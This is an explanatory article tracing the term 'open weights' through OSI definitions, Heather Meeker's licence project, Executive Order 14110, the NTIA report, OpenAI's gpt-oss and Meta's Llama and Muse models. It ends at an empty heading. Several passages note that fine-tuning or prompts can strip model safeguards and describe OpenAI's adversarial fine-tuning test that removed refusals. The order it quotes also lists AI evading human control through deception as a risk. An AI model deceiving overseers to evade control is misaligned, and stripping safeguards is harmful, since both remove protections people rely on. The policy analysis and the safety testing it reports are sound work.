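# The Term "Open Weights" and Its Adoption in Policy and Industry

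## What model weights are and how "open weights" became a separate label

"Open weights" describes an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer usually keeps the training data private, and often the training code too. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have released their R1, Qwen and Llama models this way. Since 2023, US government policy, OpenAI's announcements and a G7 typology have used the phrase or something close to it. Many people call the same models "open source", but the organisation that maintains the definition of that term for software thinks they are wrong. "Open weights" became a separate label largely because of that disagreement.

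### A model with three weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. They determine the model's output for a given input. Large language models have billions of them.

Suppose a letting agent wants to predict monthly rents from floor area and distance to the city centre, and settles on this formula:

rent = a × (area in square metres) + b × (distance in kilometres) + c

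The formula is the model's architecture. The agent's records of 1,000 signed leases are the training data. A program, the training code, starts with arbitrary values for a, b and c, predicts the rent on each lease, measures how far off it was, and adjusts the three numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops shrinking. If it finishes with a = 15, b = −40 and c = 300, those numbers are the weights. A second, much shorter program, the deployment code (or inference code), uses the formula and the weights to calculate a rent from an area and a distance. For a flat of 50 square metres, 5 kilometres out, it returns 750 − 200 + 300 = 850.

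Now suppose the agent publishes only the formula and the three numbers. A stranger who downloads them can run the model on any flat and pass copies to her friends. She can also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model a little further. If rents in her town are lower, she can collect twenty local leases, start from 15, −40 and 300, and adjust the numbers until the predictions fit. This might lower c to 180. She has to write her own training program, but she needs only twenty leases, compared with the agent's thousand.

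She cannot get back to the agent's leases. Infinitely many different sets of a thousand leases would produce the same three numbers, so the numbers cannot tell her whether the agent threw out furnished flats, skipped a district or copied half the records from a competitor. Nor can she retrain the model from scratch with the missing district put back in, because she has neither the records nor the agent's procedure. (Large language models do sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, but such scraps are a long way from an inventory.)

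For real models, training from scratch costs far more than fine-tuning, so anyone who obtains the weights has the expensive part. *How Open Source is eating AI*, an essay by swyx on Latent Space, puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 at between $4.6 million and $12 million, excluding staff and failed attempts. In March 2023, Stanford CRFM released *Alpaca*, a fine-tuned version of Meta's smallest LLaMA model that follows instructions much better than the original. The fine-tuning used 52,000 training examples, took three hours on eight processors and cost under $100, according to the part of the group's announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

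A file of weights is useless to someone who lacks the formula that uses them, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as the complete weights together with the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model handles), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The definition does not require training code.

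### What "open source" requires

Open source software grew out of the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) explains that the movement's founders believed people should have four freedoms: to run a program, to study and modify it, to distribute copies, and to distribute modified copies. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and usually convert it into a form that only a machine can use easily. Someone who receives only the converted form can run the program but will struggle to change it, so the movement made access to source code its basic demand.

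The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the standard Open Source Definition and approves licences that meet it, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert lists the definition's ten criteria in *The koan of an open-source LLM*, a March 2024 essay in Interconnects. Two of them forbid discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour, so a licence fails if it rules out commercial use, weapons research, or companies above a certain size. Another criterion requires the source code to be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program".

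What is the preferred form in which to modify a model? When the OSI took up that question, "nobody had a clear answer", according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Its own answer came in October 2024, as version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, or OSAID. The Open Source Initiative kept the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and then listed what a developer must supply so that people can exercise them:

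- Data information, meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".
- The complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under OSI-approved licences.
- The parameters, under OSI-approved terms. The OSI chose the word "terms" because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers model weights, and so whether a licence is even the right legal instrument.

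The first item requires a developer to document its training data, but not to release them. The developer must describe all the data, including any that it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list the data that are publicly available or available from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get them. This requirement is easy to misread. Young, for example, writes that the definition "includes the training data as a key element".

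The OSI's own position is a little unclear, because its FAQ sets a stronger requirement for sharing data than its definition does. In the FAQ, the OSI sorts training data into four legal classes: open, public, obtainable and unshareable. It writes that developers "must" share the open class, and it counts "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form. Neither document requires developers to share all their training data, because the OSI wants open source AI to be possible in fields such as medicine, where a hospital may lawfully train on patient records but may not publish them.

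The OSAID requires "Open Source weights" to come with the data information and the code that produced them, so weights alone cannot qualify, however permissive their licence. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, OLMo, from the research institute AI2, passed. BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience collaboration released in 2022, would probably have passed with a different licence, since its own restricts use. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, was released under the highly permissive Apache 2.0 licence but failed because it lacked the required account of how Mistral had made it.

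Mixtral, then, has weights that anyone may use for anything, and it is still not open source AI. People needed something else to call it. (The OSAID may yet change. In November 2026 the OSI reported on the first of a series of meetings about its future, the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).)

### Loose usage in 2022

The need for a name was visible two years before the OSAID. On 22 August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, called it "completely open source" that same day. But Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) recorded that the code and weights came under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence. RAIL stands for Responsible AI Licence, and licences of this family forbid certain uses, so they do not qualify as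 open source under the OSI's criteria. Alek Tarkowski, in *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, still grouped Stable Diffusion and BLOOM as "open models". He thought it more important to ask whether the definitions of openness should expand to include responsible licensing.

The words "open weights" appear in swyx's essay from about this time. He used "open source AI" throughout, but conceded near the end that by strict standards "we've been using the word wrong in this entire essay". He then divided the movement into open datasets, open models, open weights, open interfaces and open prompts. He called open weights a "new movement", begun by the research collective EleutherAI with its GPT-Neo and GPT-J models and continued with BLOOM, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper.

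*How Open Source is eating AI* (swyx, 2022) has no printed date, but it contains a later note about an event on 8 October and an invitation to a panel on 18 October, and one reader's archive shows that it was online by 24 October 2022. He kept editing it into November and evidently revised the passage on open weights at some point, since it thanks EleutherAI's Stella Biderman for the credit to her group. His use of the phrase therefore probably dates from autumn 2022. There are weak grounds for calling him its inventor, because elsewhere in the essay he remarks in passing that the norm had been "not to offer open weights", as if readers would understand the words without explanation.

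His list also includes models with different kinds of licence. OpenAI released Whisper under the MIT licence, which permits any use, while Stable Diffusion and BLOOM carried restrictions. People could download all of the models on the list.

Others had the same idea but did not call it "open weights". In February 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) set out six levels of access to AI systems, from fully closed to fully open. The fifth level, just below fully open, was "downloadable".

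### The 2023 definition

The first attempt to define "Open Weights" precisely came on 8 June 2023 and focused on licences. Heather Meeker, a technology licensing lawyer and partner at the investment firm OSS Capital, announced that the firm was opening a project to define the term. Her main argument in *Toward an Open Weights Definition* was that the work was urgent because developers were choosing between models with no agreed standard to tell them what they were getting. She hoped the project would fit with the Open Source Initiative's own work, which her firm had promised to sponsor, but she did not want to wait for it.

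The project's GitHub page, Open-Weights' *Open Weights*, says the existing definition of open source can't simply be applied to weights because they are "not human-readable nor debuggable". A programmer can read source code, find the fault and fix it, but weights are large tables of numbers, and nobody can tell what they mean by looking at them. In the three-weight rent model, anyone can see that −40 means rent falls by 40 for each kilometre from the centre, but in a model with billions of weights, hardly any single number has such a plain meaning.

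The page also describes studying and modifying weights as "non-trivial, or functionally impossible". "Non-trivial" is fair, but "functionally impossible" was already too strong for modifying them, because the Alpaca team had changed a model's behaviour for under $100 three months earlier. However, a person fine-tuning a model supplies examples and lets a program adjust the weights, without learning what each one does, so the case for treating weights as a different kind of object from source code still holds.

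Meeker kept the project narrow, leaving out privacy, ethics and rights in the training data, all of which she called important and slow to resolve. She would not leave the standard to governments either. The project's GitHub page says that two years of official "rhetoric" had produced no useful one. Meeker insisted on keeping the rule against discrimination and "Freedom Zero", the free software movement's name for the freedom to run a program for any purpose. People who wanted ethical restrictions in their licences could write their own standard under another name.

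The catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces the project's model licence, the *Open Weights Permissive License Version 1.0.0*. The licence grants the right to do anything with the licensed material that would otherwise infringe the licensor's copyright, patents or trade secrets, and withholds only trademark and publicity rights. It has no list of forbidden uses, no limit on company size and no ban on commercial use. A recipient who modifies the weights may release the result on any terms, including closed ones. The project had no plans for a "copyleft" version, which would require modified copies to carry the same freedoms as the original.

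Meeker did not settle what a licensor must disclose "to make the licensed material open". She wrote that a definition would have to do so, and she expected this to be the hardest part. The OSAID later answered the question for open source AI by requiring training code and data information, while the term "Open Weights" remained in use without either requirement.

### Sijbrandij's five categories

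On 27 June 2023, nineteen days after the launch, Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab, tried to fit the new term into a larger scheme in *AI weights are not open "source"* (Sijbrandij, 2023). He repeated the complaint that it makes no sense to call weights open source when they are not source code. He then sorted licences by what they permit, using categories he drew up with Meeker's input.

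| Category | What the licence permits | Sijbrandij's example or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nothing without the owner's explicit permission | Fully closed licences |
| Collaborator | Non-commercial use by approved parties, under a non-disclosure agreement | Meta's first LLaMA release |
| Available | Download and non-commercial use by anyone | Creative Commons Noncommercial |
| Ethical | Commercial use, but with limits on purpose or behaviour | The RAIL licences |
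| Open | Any use by anyone, in line with the OSI's ten criteria | "Open Weights" |

Under this scheme, Stable Diffusion's weights would be "Ethical Weights". Sijbrandij objected to the word "Open" in the name of its licence and proposed renaming the licence family "EthicalRAIL". Weights that anyone could download but nobody could use commercially would be "Available weights", a name similar to the "Weights Available" label that the G7 later adopted. Only weights in the last row would be called "open". He presented the scheme as a defence against "open washing", the practice of describing a product as more open than it is.

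Sijbrandij also wrote that "Open Weights" was "already gaining traction as the default name" for what people had been calling open source weights. He offered no figures and had worked on his categories with the person promoting the term, so his claim is weak evidence of how widely people used it, though it is good evidence of what he and Meeker meant by it. As a defined term, "Open Weights" began as a strict licence standard, although people had probably been using the words more loosely since the previous autumn.

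### Two senses

The looser usage prevailed. By March 2024, Lambert was describing "open LLM" as short for "open-weights LLM" (large language model), which he took to cover any such model "with weights available". He applied the term both to Llama, whose licence has restrictions that the OSI's criteria rule out, and to Mistral's Apache-licensed models. He also admitted that he had copied Meta in calling Llama 2 open source until Biderman corrected him. For Lambert, the new phrase avoided the false suggestion that developers had released everything, but it no longer implied anything about the licence.

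The term "open weights" now has two meanings. In the access sense, a model is open-weight if the public can download its weights, under any licence. In the licence sense, Open Weights are weights released on terms as free as an open source licence, with no limits on who may use them or for what. Any model that meets the licence definition also meets the access definition, but Llama and Stable Diffusion meet only the access definition.

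Today, "open-weight" used without qualification usually refers to access to the weights rather than to the licence terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the category as "weights available for download" and gives both Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples, although DeepSeek's terms are much freer. This usage is probably common because the people who use the word most, researchers and those who study risk, mainly want to know whether outsiders can run and alter the model. Someone who has the weights can do both, whether or not the licence permits it.

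People who work on open source still use the licence sense. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), on its page about the term, credits Meeker's definition and refers to parameters shared under an "OSI Approved License". A separate draft, OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, closely follows the Open Source Definition and recommends "Open Weight" wherever the training data are missing or lack a suitable licence. Bridgwater (2025) covered the draft in Forbes, in *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity*. Two months earlier, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2024) made a similar suggestion for models whose developers withhold data, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*. The OSI accepts the label but ranks it below open source in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (Open Source Initiative, 2026).

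Some writers conflate the two senses without noticing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reserves "open-weight" for models whose parameters are publicly downloadable and "can be freely modified and fine-tuned". Llama qualifies if "can" means that nothing physically stops the user, but if it means that the user has permission, the answer depends on the licence.

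## Executive Order 14110 and the term in government policy

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, four months after Meeker and Sijbrandij published their licence-based definitions. One section covers powerful models that anyone can download. Instead of "open source" or "open weights", it uses the term "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights", which does not mention licences.

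### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a dual-use foundation model by five conditions. A model has to meet all of them:

- Its training data are broad. A model trained only on chest X-rays would fail.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns from raw data, for example by predicting the next word of a text, without people labelling the examples.
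- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order lists three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception.

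Under the order, a model still meets the definition if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. The definition therefore depends on the model's underlying ability, however it behaves at release. A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents could qualify if a little fine-tuning would make it answer.

The size condition is vague. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that later had to apply it, set the threshold at 10 billion parameters, which excludes the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA that Stanford turned into Alpaca. The condition about dangerous tasks is even harder to apply because it requires finding out what a model can do. NTIA mostly avoided this problem by treating "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms in the glossary of *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*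 (2024), while acknowledging that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities. Its description of Mixtral as a dual-use foundation model therefore does not establish that Mixtral is dangerous.

### What Section 4.6 asked for

Section 4.2, one of two places where the order mentions weights, treats them as property to guard. It required companies developing dual-use foundation models to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights and how the companies were protecting them. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

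Section 4.6 covered models whose weights were already widely available. It said that wide availability can greatly help innovation but can also create "substantial security risks", for example because people can strip out a model's safeguards. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report to President Biden, but did not restrict the publication of any model. The consultation had to cover the dangers of people fine-tuning these models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research, including AI safety research, and possible voluntary, regulatory or international ways to manage both.

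### Why "widely available model weights"

The drafters did not explain their choice of phrase, but its advantage is fairly clear. An official can check whether the public can download a file without reading a licence, whereas people disagreed about which models counted as "open". The OSI would not publish its definition of open source AI for another year, and Meta was calling Llama 2 open source although its licence breaks the OSI's rules. If Biden had ordered a study of "open source models", the Commerce Department would have had to choose a definition before it could begin, and a strict one would have excluded Llama.

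Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, but by early March 2023 someone had leaked them online. The weights were then widely available, even though LLaMA was still a restricted model under any definition based on the licence.

The phrase also picks out the step that a developer cannot take back. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can ban a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of its report, explains what changes after publication:

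- Outsiders can fine-tune the safeguards away and pass the altered model on.
- The developer cannot recall the weights. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can go on sharing it. Mistral released Mixtral over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.
- People can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do. This is also why a hospital or bank might want such a model, since its data never leave the building.

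These three differences are matters of degree. NTIA acknowledged that people also use prompts to get around the safeguards of closed models, and that very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown requests are more likely to work. None of the differences depends on the licence. Some licences forbid harmful uses, but NTIA observed that such terms can be hard to enforce. They are also unlikely to deter someone planning a chemical attack.

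The phrase "widely available" fits the benefits less well. A start-up that wants to build a product on a model needs permission as well as a copy, and the phrase does not indicate whether it has permission.

The word "widely" was also hard to define. NTIA opened its consultation in February 2024 with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in which it conceded that "wide availability" had no clearer definition than "openness". It asked whether weights should count as widely available once 10,000 entities had them, once a million did, or only on open publication. GitHub replied that most files posted in public stay obscure, so availability depends on whether platforms spread them. NTIA chose no number. Its glossary covers models whose weights "have been released openly to the public", through downloads or other mechanisms, and sets no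 condition about the licence. Read literally, "released" might exclude a leak like LLaMA's, which the order's phrase would include.

### From the long phrase to "open-weight"

In 2024, NTIA and Hugging Face both shortened "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights" to "open-weight" models. The press release that NTIA (2024) issued with its request for comment on 21 February was headed "NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models". Hugging Face's comment, *2024 NTIA Response* (2024), explicitly defined "open-weight models" as models with widely available weights. The fact sheet that NTIA (2024) published with its report on 30 July also used "open-weight". The report's official short form is "open foundation model", but it also uses "open-weight" repeatedly.

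The US government arrived at the access sense by shortening its own phrase. That sense includes none of the conditions that Meeker had attached to "Open Weights" a year earlier.

### The NTIA report

NTIA received 332 comments, including one from OpenAI, and held two public events. It treated openness as a spectrum, citing Solaiman's work on levels of release. Developers can publish or withhold weights, code, data and documentation separately, and can attach different restrictions to each. They can give vetted researchers access first and the public later. They can also build a closed product on an open model, so the same model may be open at one stage and closed at the next. For its analysis, though, NTIA used the criterion in Biden's order, which was whether the weights were publicly available.

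NTIA then considered the marginal risk of making a model's weights public. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from similar models with private weights, the risk from smaller models and other technology such as search engines, and the risk from weights that people had already downloaded. It applied the same three comparisons to benefits.

One worry is that criminals will use a new downloadable model to write fraudulent emails. Releasing the model adds no marginal risk of this if closed models write such emails equally well, if a small model is good enough, or if last year's downloadable models already write convincing ones.

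Commenters as different as Meta, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security supported this approach, and it stops regulators from blaming open models for harms that would happen without them. But the comparison with smaller models leaves out some real harms. NTIA reported that people were making sexual abuse images of children using downloadable models with far fewer than 10 billion parameters. If small models can produce these images as well as large ones, the harm doesn't count as a marginal risk of the large ones, however serious it is.

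I'd also worry about the comparison with earlier releases.

If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass a comparison with the previous one, even though the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first. NTIA acknowledged part of this problem, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It also acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

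NTIA considered three policies:

- **Restrict the publication of weights.** NTIA expected this to slow safety research and to push investment and talent abroad. It would also achieve little if other countries went on publishing. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights.
- **Monitor the models and build the capacity to respond.** This keeps the benefits and buys time, but it costs money and places burdens on companies, especially small ones.
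- **Accept or promote openness**, by leaving the field alone or by supporting it with subsidies and procurement rules. Developers would face the least regulation, but the government would know less about the risks and have fewer means of reducing them.

NTIA recommended monitoring because the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It said the government should collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model or a class of models crossed them, possibly by limiting access to weights. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to do this.

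Because nobody can withdraw a capability once a downloadable model has it, NTIA wanted officials to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Tests of the best closed models would give early warning of capabilities that open-weight models might soon have. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers published the weights.

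### The wording after January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), but the vocabulary remained in use.

A week before the revocation, Biden's Commerce Department had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful "closed-weight" models. The rule did not cover published weights, whatever their licence. This gave the access sense of "open weights" legal effect for the first time, though through the opposite term, "closed-weight". The rule would have created a new export category for weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

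In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan paired the terms "open-source and open-weight", which covers Llama whether or not Llama counts as open source. The plan did not distinguish between the two kinds of model and described both as freely available for anyone to download and modify. The International AI Safety Report's definition is also based on access. The policy had moved from NTIA's monitoring towards promotion, and the government promised a supportive environment for open models.

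The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence, which lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not extend to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that allow only research or that restrict companies above a certain number of users. Llama's licence has a user threshold of that kind, so Llama does not qualify for the exemption, although it counts as open-weight under US policy.

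The difference makes sense given each text's purpose. Biden's drafters wanted to study a hazard that comes with access to model weights. The EU was granting a privilege to people who share their work freely, so it had reason to check that they do.

### The exemption of August 2026

In August 2026 the US government also gave open models special treatment, but apparently on the basis of access. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a new order Trump signed on 2 June, called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to "covered frontier models". In July an industry letter argued against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. On 4 August officials showed the framework to AI companies, and people briefed on it told reporters that open models were exempt.

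The reports describe the exemption differently. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines covered models as "closed-source" models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excludes "open models". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) refers to "so-called open-source or open-weight models". *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as limited to open-weight models made by US companies.

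If "closed-source" means anything that is not open source, Mixtral is closed-source by the OSI's definition, and so are most models with downloadable weights. If the exemption follows the licence sense of "open weights", Mixtral is exempt and Llama is not. If it follows the access sense, both are exempt. The access sense is the most likely reading because US officials have used the term that way since 2024. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, also defines the exempt models by access to the weights.

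Even under that reading, the exemption has a timing problem. The government reviews a model during the 30 days before release, when nobody outside the company can download the weights, so "open-weight" describes only what the developer plans to do. A developer could claim the exemption, launch the model as a paid service, and publish the weights months later or never. The framework may address this, but the White House has kept its text secret.

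The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the reason for singling out these models in 2023. If a problem turns up after release, the developer of a closed model can add a safeguard or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall published weights. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, and NTIA had recommended it for some of them. In defence of the exemption, the review is voluntary, and open models did not yet match the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted. Testing closed models would thus give some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do, though less as the gap closes.

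A separate difficulty is that a voluntary American scheme was never likely to reach Chinese models. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Some of the debate has turned to export controls. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can still work, but only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

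It is unclear whether the exemption still stands. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the August meeting told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua reported that exempt models might face review if their capabilities jumped. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not check which models it exempted or how it defined them.

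## How OpenAI and Meta came to use the label

Other developers used similar words for their releases before OpenAI or Meta did. Mistral announced Mixtral in December 2023 as a model "with open weights" and an Apache 2.0 licence. Google introduced its Gemma models in February 2024 as "open models", under its own terms, which restrict use. By August 2025, VentureBeat was listing both Mistral's and Google's models as "open weights", while noting Gemma's restrictions.

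OpenAI had kept its main language models closed for six years and adopted the label "open weights" when it needed a name for an exception. Meta adopted it after years of publishing the weights of its Llama models and calling the models open source, a description the OSI disputed.

### What OpenAI released in August 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first downloadable language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre processor. The smaller has 21 billion and needs only 16 GB of memory, so it can run on a laptop. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the public received:

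- the weights of both models, under Apache 2.0;
- the tokenizer;
- a renderer, which is a small program that lays out a conversation in the format OpenAI used in training;
- reference code for running the models, with some example tools;
- the model card itself, which describes the architecture and reports the results of tests.

OpenAI released the architecture, weights and deployment code, but not the training data or training code. It described the data only briefly, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The data ended in June 2024 and was filtered to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity.

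In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) reported that OpenAI had also held back the routing mechanism, the part of the model that decides which of its sub-networks ("experts") handle each piece of text. This is wrong, because OpenAI describes the router in the model card and nobody could run the model without it. Goldman also reported a more credible remark by the analyst Dylan Patel, who thought OpenAI had deliberately built the models from publicly known components so that the release would reveal none of its own inventions.

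### "Open-weight" models and "open-sourced" code

In its announcement of the gpt-oss models, OpenAI is careful to call them "open-weight" or simply "open", never "open source". It does say it is "open-sourcing" the tokenizer and the renderer, and it promises to "open-source" a set of test data from a safety competition. The name "gpt-oss" blurs the distinction, since "OSS" usually stands for open source software, and OpenAI does not explain the name.

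The distinction is reasonable. A tokenizer and a renderer are ordinary software, with source code that a programmer can read and change. Meeker and Sijbrandij complained in 2023 that weights are not software of this kind.

Apache 2.0 alone would settle whether the gpt-oss models also count as Open Weights in the licence sense, but OpenAI added a separate usage policy. OpenAI states on a help page that the rights under Apache 2.0 are "subject to" that policy. The *USAGE POLICY* is two sentences long and doesn't list forbidden uses. In the first sentence, OpenAI says it hopes people will use its tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically". In the second, the user agrees to obey all applicable law.

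The requirement to obey the law adds almost nothing in practice, because the law binds users anyway. The policy does not exclude any industry, country or size of company. A strict reader could still object that it makes obeying the law a promise to OpenAI, which Apache 2.0 alone does not require. That objection would matter if OpenAI treated a breach of an unrelated law as grounds for withdrawing the licence. Otherwise, gpt-oss meets both the licence sense and the access sense of the term, and Hugging Face was fair to call the policy "minimal".

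According to VentureBeat, OpenAI told reporters that it chose Apache 2.0 because a permissive licence was developers' top request. Yet the company called the models "open-weight", a term that in its usual sense doesn't indicate how permissive the licence is.

### The safety test and OpenAI's earlier views

The risks OpenAI describes in the model card help explain that choice, because they come from access to the weights. Like NTIA, OpenAI warns that attackers could fine-tune the weights and that it could not withdraw them once published.

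In March 2024, OpenAI sent the NTIA consultation a comment that it presented as following from its "longstanding views on open model weights". The comment quotes an earlier statement that anyone assessing "an open-weights release's risks" should test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning.

To simulate an attacker, OpenAI fine-tuned private copies of gpt-oss-120b on specialised biology and cybersecurity data until they no longer refused requests in those fields, then measured what they could do. Even with OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match, the altered models did not reach "High" capability under the company's safety framework. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

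OpenAI also asked whether the release would advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that this was unlikely, since at least one existing open model already came close to the fine-tuned version on most of the evaluations. NTIA had used the same marginal-risk reasoning, which has the same weakness over a series of releases. The first test is more informative because it compares the model with a fixed threshold. However, it can't rule out that someone will later invent a better fine-tuning method, when the weights will still be in circulation.

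### Did the OSAID force OpenAI's choice of words?

In a press article, *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*, Jackson (2025) wrote that OpenAI avoided "open source" because the OSI's definition requires a developer to publish its training data. Jackson added that OpenAI would not do that, probably because copyright holders were suing it over where its data came from.

The OSAID requires a detailed description of the training data, not the data themselves, so the premise is wrong. But gpt-oss still fails the definition, because its training code is missing and a few sentences about trillions of tokens would not let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system. Jackson's point about the lawsuits may also hold, because a company facing them has good reason not to list its sources in detail.

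A bigger problem for this explanation is that OpenAI was writing about "open-weights" releases in March 2024, seven months before the OSI finished its definition. The definition may have given OpenAI a reason to keep the phrase, but it can't be the source.

OpenAI gives no reason for the label in either the announcement or the model card. The "Why open-weights" section of its help page covers only why a customer might want such a model: to run it on their own machines, keep control of their data and fine-tune it. The most likely explanation is that US officials had been discussing "open-weight" models since early 2024, OpenAI had replied to them in the same terms, and the phrase was accurate. The company also wanted officials to notice the release. Jackson quotes an OpenAI blog post that described its "open-weights models" as designed "to align with US policy priorities", only weeks after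 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had endorsed open-source and open-weight AI.

### Meta and the Llama licence

Meta had much less justification for calling its models open source than OpenAI would have had with gpt-oss. The Llama licence requires any company whose service has more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence from Meta. In *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, a talk about how developers use the word "open", Toscano (2025) also noted that the Llama 4 licence bars use within the European Union. He thought this might be a response to new regulation there.

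Jackson reported that the OSI does not accept Llama as open source because of its commercial restrictions. The user threshold affects only a handful of very large companies, but the OSI's rule against discriminating between persons or groups has no exception for small groups. An exception would be hard to limit, because if a developer could exclude its five largest rivals and still call its model open source, it isn't obvious why it couldn't also exclude the next fifty.

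In April 2026 Meta stopped publishing the weights of its best model when it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, as a proprietary product. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a break from the "open source Llama model family", while DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* called it a pivot away from Meta's "open-weights strategy". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that the Muse family would include "new open source models".

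The first of these, Muse Glimmer, arrived on 10 August 2026. It is a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0. Willison, who had called Stable Diffusion "completely open source" in 2022, described the licence in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026) as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

On its developer site, Meta introduced Glimmer as "an open-weight model built for local agents". Meta had called Llama "open source" under a licence that the OSI rejects, but it used the more modest label for Glimmer, whose licence the OSI approves. Glimmer probably still falls short of the OSAID, because an outsider trying to rebuild it from scratch would have had trouble obtaining some of the training material. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026)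 explains that Meta trained Glimmer partly on material generated by the Muse Spark models, which were closed at the time.

Meta called the product "open-weight," but Zuckerberg still used the older phrase, "open source," for the political cause. In an essay published on the day of the release, he argued that "American open source models" should be the best in the world and that the US government should remove the obstacles in their way. He probably preferred "open source" when asking for public support because it has the better reputation and Meta had spent years associating itself with it.

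### The promised weights of Muse Spark 1.2

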